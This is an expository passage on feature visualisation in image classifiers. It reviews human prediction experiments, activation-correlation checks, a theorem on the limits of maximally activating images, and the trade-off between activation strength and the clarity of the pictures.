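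The networks ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million. Some had trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and others on 400 million captioned images. Their ImageNet accuracy ranged from about 60% to about 85%.

People's scores varied much less. With photographs as examples, participants were right about 80% of the time for every network, and most differences between networks were not statistically significant. They scored lower on the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformers, than on InceptionV1. This fits Cammarata's comparison of networks of different sizes, although he judged the units himself and these participants only had to predict responses.

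With synthetic pictures, scores tended to be lower for more accurate networks. Part of this difference may come from how the pictures were made. Researchers had developed the method mainly on InceptionV1, and Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel could adjust only its most important settings for each of the other networks. They left out synthetic pictures of the vision transformers because there was no generally accepted way to make them. The scores with photographs don't depend on this method, so they are better evidence that size and accuracy did not improve scores.

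People made significantly better predictions with synthetic pictures from a ResNet50 trained to be robust than with those from an ordinary ResNet50. The robust network's pictures also led to better predictions than pictures from any other network except InceptionV1. The pictures from robust networks are therefore more informative as well as more recognisable. But photographs were far more helpful, even for the robust network.

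The scores of around 80% also depend on the choice of photographs. When Zimmermann and colleagues used less extreme photographs, performance dropped sharply. People who have seen a unit's strongest examples can therefore recognise another very strong one, but they are much worse at predicting the unit's responses to the more ordinary photographs that make up most of a network's input.

These experiments all test units inside a network. The same task would be pointless for the dumbbell logit, because participants could ignore the optimised picture and choose the photograph with a dumbbell in it. A useful version would show people the picture, including the arms, and ask them to predict which photographs of dumbbells the network will fail to recognise.

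### Do pictures and photographs activate the same units?

In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues compared category pictures with photographs without asking anyone to make predictions. They reasoned that if a synthetic picture shows what makes the network recognise a cat, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats throughout the network.

They chose ten ImageNet categories at random and made ten pictures of each by maximising its logit in InceptionV1. At every layer, they measured the rank correlation between the activations that two images produce, which is high when the same activations are relatively strong for both images. They compared photographs of the same category, photographs of different categories, and pictures with photographs of the same category. They then put the results on a common scale:

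$$\frac{r_{\text{picture}}-r_{\text{different}}}{r_{\text{same}}-r_{\text{different}}}$$

Suppose that, at some layer, the correlation is 0.30 between two photographs of cats, 0.20 between a photograph of a cat and one of an aeroplane, and 0.21 between a synthetic cat and a photograph of a cat. The score is then (0.21 − 0.20)/(0.30 − 0.20), or 0.1. A score of 1 would mean that the synthetic cat resembles photographs of cats as closely as they resemble each other, and a score of 0 would mean that it resembles them no more than a photograph of an aeroplane does.

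The scores were close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers. They rose only in the last third, where some increase is expected because the search had made the category's logit as high as possible. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images.

The result shows that these pictures and photographs produce high logits through different patterns of activation, but the reason for the difference is less clear. The correlation compares activations position by position, so a picture with six cats' heads scattered around the frame could get a low score even if it activated the same detectors as a photograph with one head in the middle. Photographs of a category also vary in layout, but probably less. Averaging each channel over all positions before computing the correlation would show whether the pictures contain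 the wrong features or only put the right ones in unusual places. The check also covered only one network and one way of making pictures.

Strongly activating photographs would pass this check easily, because the network processes them like any other photographs. That may be one reason they were better examples in the prediction experiments.

### What a maximum leaves open

The same researchers also asked how well someone could predict a unit's response to any other image from a perfect visualisation. Such a visualisation would show exactly which image activates the unit most, which activates it least, and how strong both activations are.

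A function of one variable shows the difficulty. Let $x$ run from 0 to 1 and stand for how clearly an image shows a V shape, and consider three units:

$$f_1(x)=x,\qquad f_2(x)=x^{20},\qquad f_3(x)=1-(1-x)^{20}$$

All three units have their lowest activation, 0, at $x=0$ and their highest, 1, at $x=1$, so a perfect search would produce the same two pictures for each. But at $x=0.5$ the first unit's activation is 0.5, the second's is about 0.000001 and the third's is about 0.999999. The second unit barely responds to any but the clearest Vs, and the third responds almost fully to a faint one.

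Somebody who knew only a unit's minimum and maximum activation could always guess the midpoint and never be wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no prediction method can guarantee anything better for neural networks in general. For any unit, there is another with the same minimum and maximum for which the prediction is wrong by at least half the range. No method can even reliably predict whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

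Knowing more about the function helps little. Knowing that the activation never falls as $x$ rises doesn't help us tell the three units apart, because it is true of all of them. If we know that the function is convex, meaning that its graph never rises above a straight line joining two of its points, we can rule out $f_3$. The activation at 0.5 must then lie between 0 and 0.5, so a guess of 0.25 is wrong by at most 0.25. We can work out every activation from the two ends only if we know that the graph is a straight line.

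With more than one pixel, even a straight-line relationship may not be enough. If a unit adds up weighted pixel values and each pixel can vary between 0 and 1, the best image sets every pixel with a positive weight to 1 and every pixel with a negative weight to 0. This shows the sign of each weight but not its size. (Erhan and colleagues' limit on the overall size of the pixel values avoids this problem for units in the first layer.)

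The theorem is consistent with the experiments, in which people did tell strong activations from weak ones, because it rules out only a guarantee of success. People assume that an image resembling the strongest examples will also produce a strong activation, and for most of the units tested this was evidently true of extreme photographs. The theorem implies that the assumption fails for other possible units, and Geirhos and colleagues know of no way to tell in advance whether it holds for a given unit. They leave open how often training produces units for which it fails. Until that is known, the human scores are better evidence about trained networks than the worst case is.

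The researchers looked for signs that simpler units are easier to understand. For 84 units of InceptionV1, they started the search from strongly activating photographs and measured how sharply it changed direction early on. People tended to make better predictions about units whose searches started out straighter, with a correlation of −0.36 between the angle and the prediction score. A second measure, how far the whole search strayed from a straight line, showed no relationship with the score. The researchers call this evidence preliminary.

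They also demonstrated that anyone with access to a network can alter its visualisations while leaving its behaviour on photographs almost unchanged.

### Stronger activation, clearer picture?

The pictures that activate a unit most strongly are not always the clearest, which weakens the case for searching for the highest activation. In Borowski and colleagues' experiment, the synthetic pictures activated the units about ten times as strongly as the photographs did, but the photographs were more useful. When the researchers stopped the search as soon as a picture matched the photographs' activation, the results had little contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful. A picture can therefore activate a unit as strongly as a good photograph does without showing a person what the unit responds to.

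Bladon and Bent reported a similar mismatch in 2026 in their model of brain responses. They ran the search for the face-selective region five times from different random starts. All the pictures contained features such as eyes, noses or jaws, but the one with the highest predicted response was not clearly the most face-like. The clearest face their method produced, which they put in place of one of the five, had a lower predicted response. A colour picture scored slightly higher than a grey one (0.343 against 0.339), but it had a layer of fine, unnatural texture over the face.

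This finding rests on the two authors' inspection of a handful of pictures. They recommend choosing representative pictures by eye instead of by activation, which is risky when the researcher already knows what the region is supposed to prefer. Someone looking for a face will tend to pick the picture with the best face, which will then seem to confirm what they expected.

The pictures for two other brain regions were poor guides to what those regions respond to. The pictures for a region known to respond to scenes and buildings consisted of parallel lines, from which few people would guess "scenes". The picture for V3, an early visual region, had a predicted response of 0.179 in V3 but 0.251 in the neighbouring region V4. The model's predictions would therefore support a viewer who thought the picture showed what V4 prefers.

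Zhou and colleagues explain part of the tension between activation and clarity mathematically. For a given average activation, their tilted distribution departs as little as possible from natural images, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. A higher average therefore requires a greater departure, even with an ideal method. They illustrate this with artificial "images" of two numbers each. The table shows the distance from the original distribution, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. The last column gives the distance when only images above an activation cut-off are kept, which resembles collecting a unit's top photographs.

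| Average activation | Tilted distribution | Images above a cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 0.51 | 0.62 |

Pictures that are a small distance from natural images should be easier to recognise, but that distance doesn't show whether they help people predict a network's behaviour. Zhou and colleagues' ratings and VITAL's CLIP scores don't measure this either. Borowski and colleagues' task would be a natural next test for both methods, because the pictures these methods produce look much more like photographs than the ones people saw in 2020.

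### Pictures as hypotheses

Defenders of visualisation can reply that they never meant a picture to settle what a unit does. *Feature Visualization* conceded that the method would never give a completely satisfactory understanding on its own. On this view, a picture suggests a hypothesis, which researchers then test by other means, as they did with the noodles from the activation atlas. Geirhos and colleagues similarly recommend using visualisations to explore a network but not to confirm claims about it, and always looking at photographs as well.

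This is a good answer to the theorem, because a hypothesis doesn't need a guarantee, but a weaker answer to the prediction experiments, which measured how good the hypotheses were. People formed better hypotheses from photographs than from synthetic pictures in the two-photograph task, and equally good ones from either in the covering task. The group that saw both kinds of picture did no better than the others in the covering task, so that experiment doesn't support the idea that each kind supplies what the other lacks.

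Synthetic pictures could still be worth making if they suggested things that the top photographs don't show, such as the flowers that also activated Yosinski and colleagues' channel for dogs' faces. The prediction experiments were unlikely to detect this advantage because they mostly used photographs from the very top of the ranking. A better test would use photographs that activate a unit without resembling its strongest examples.
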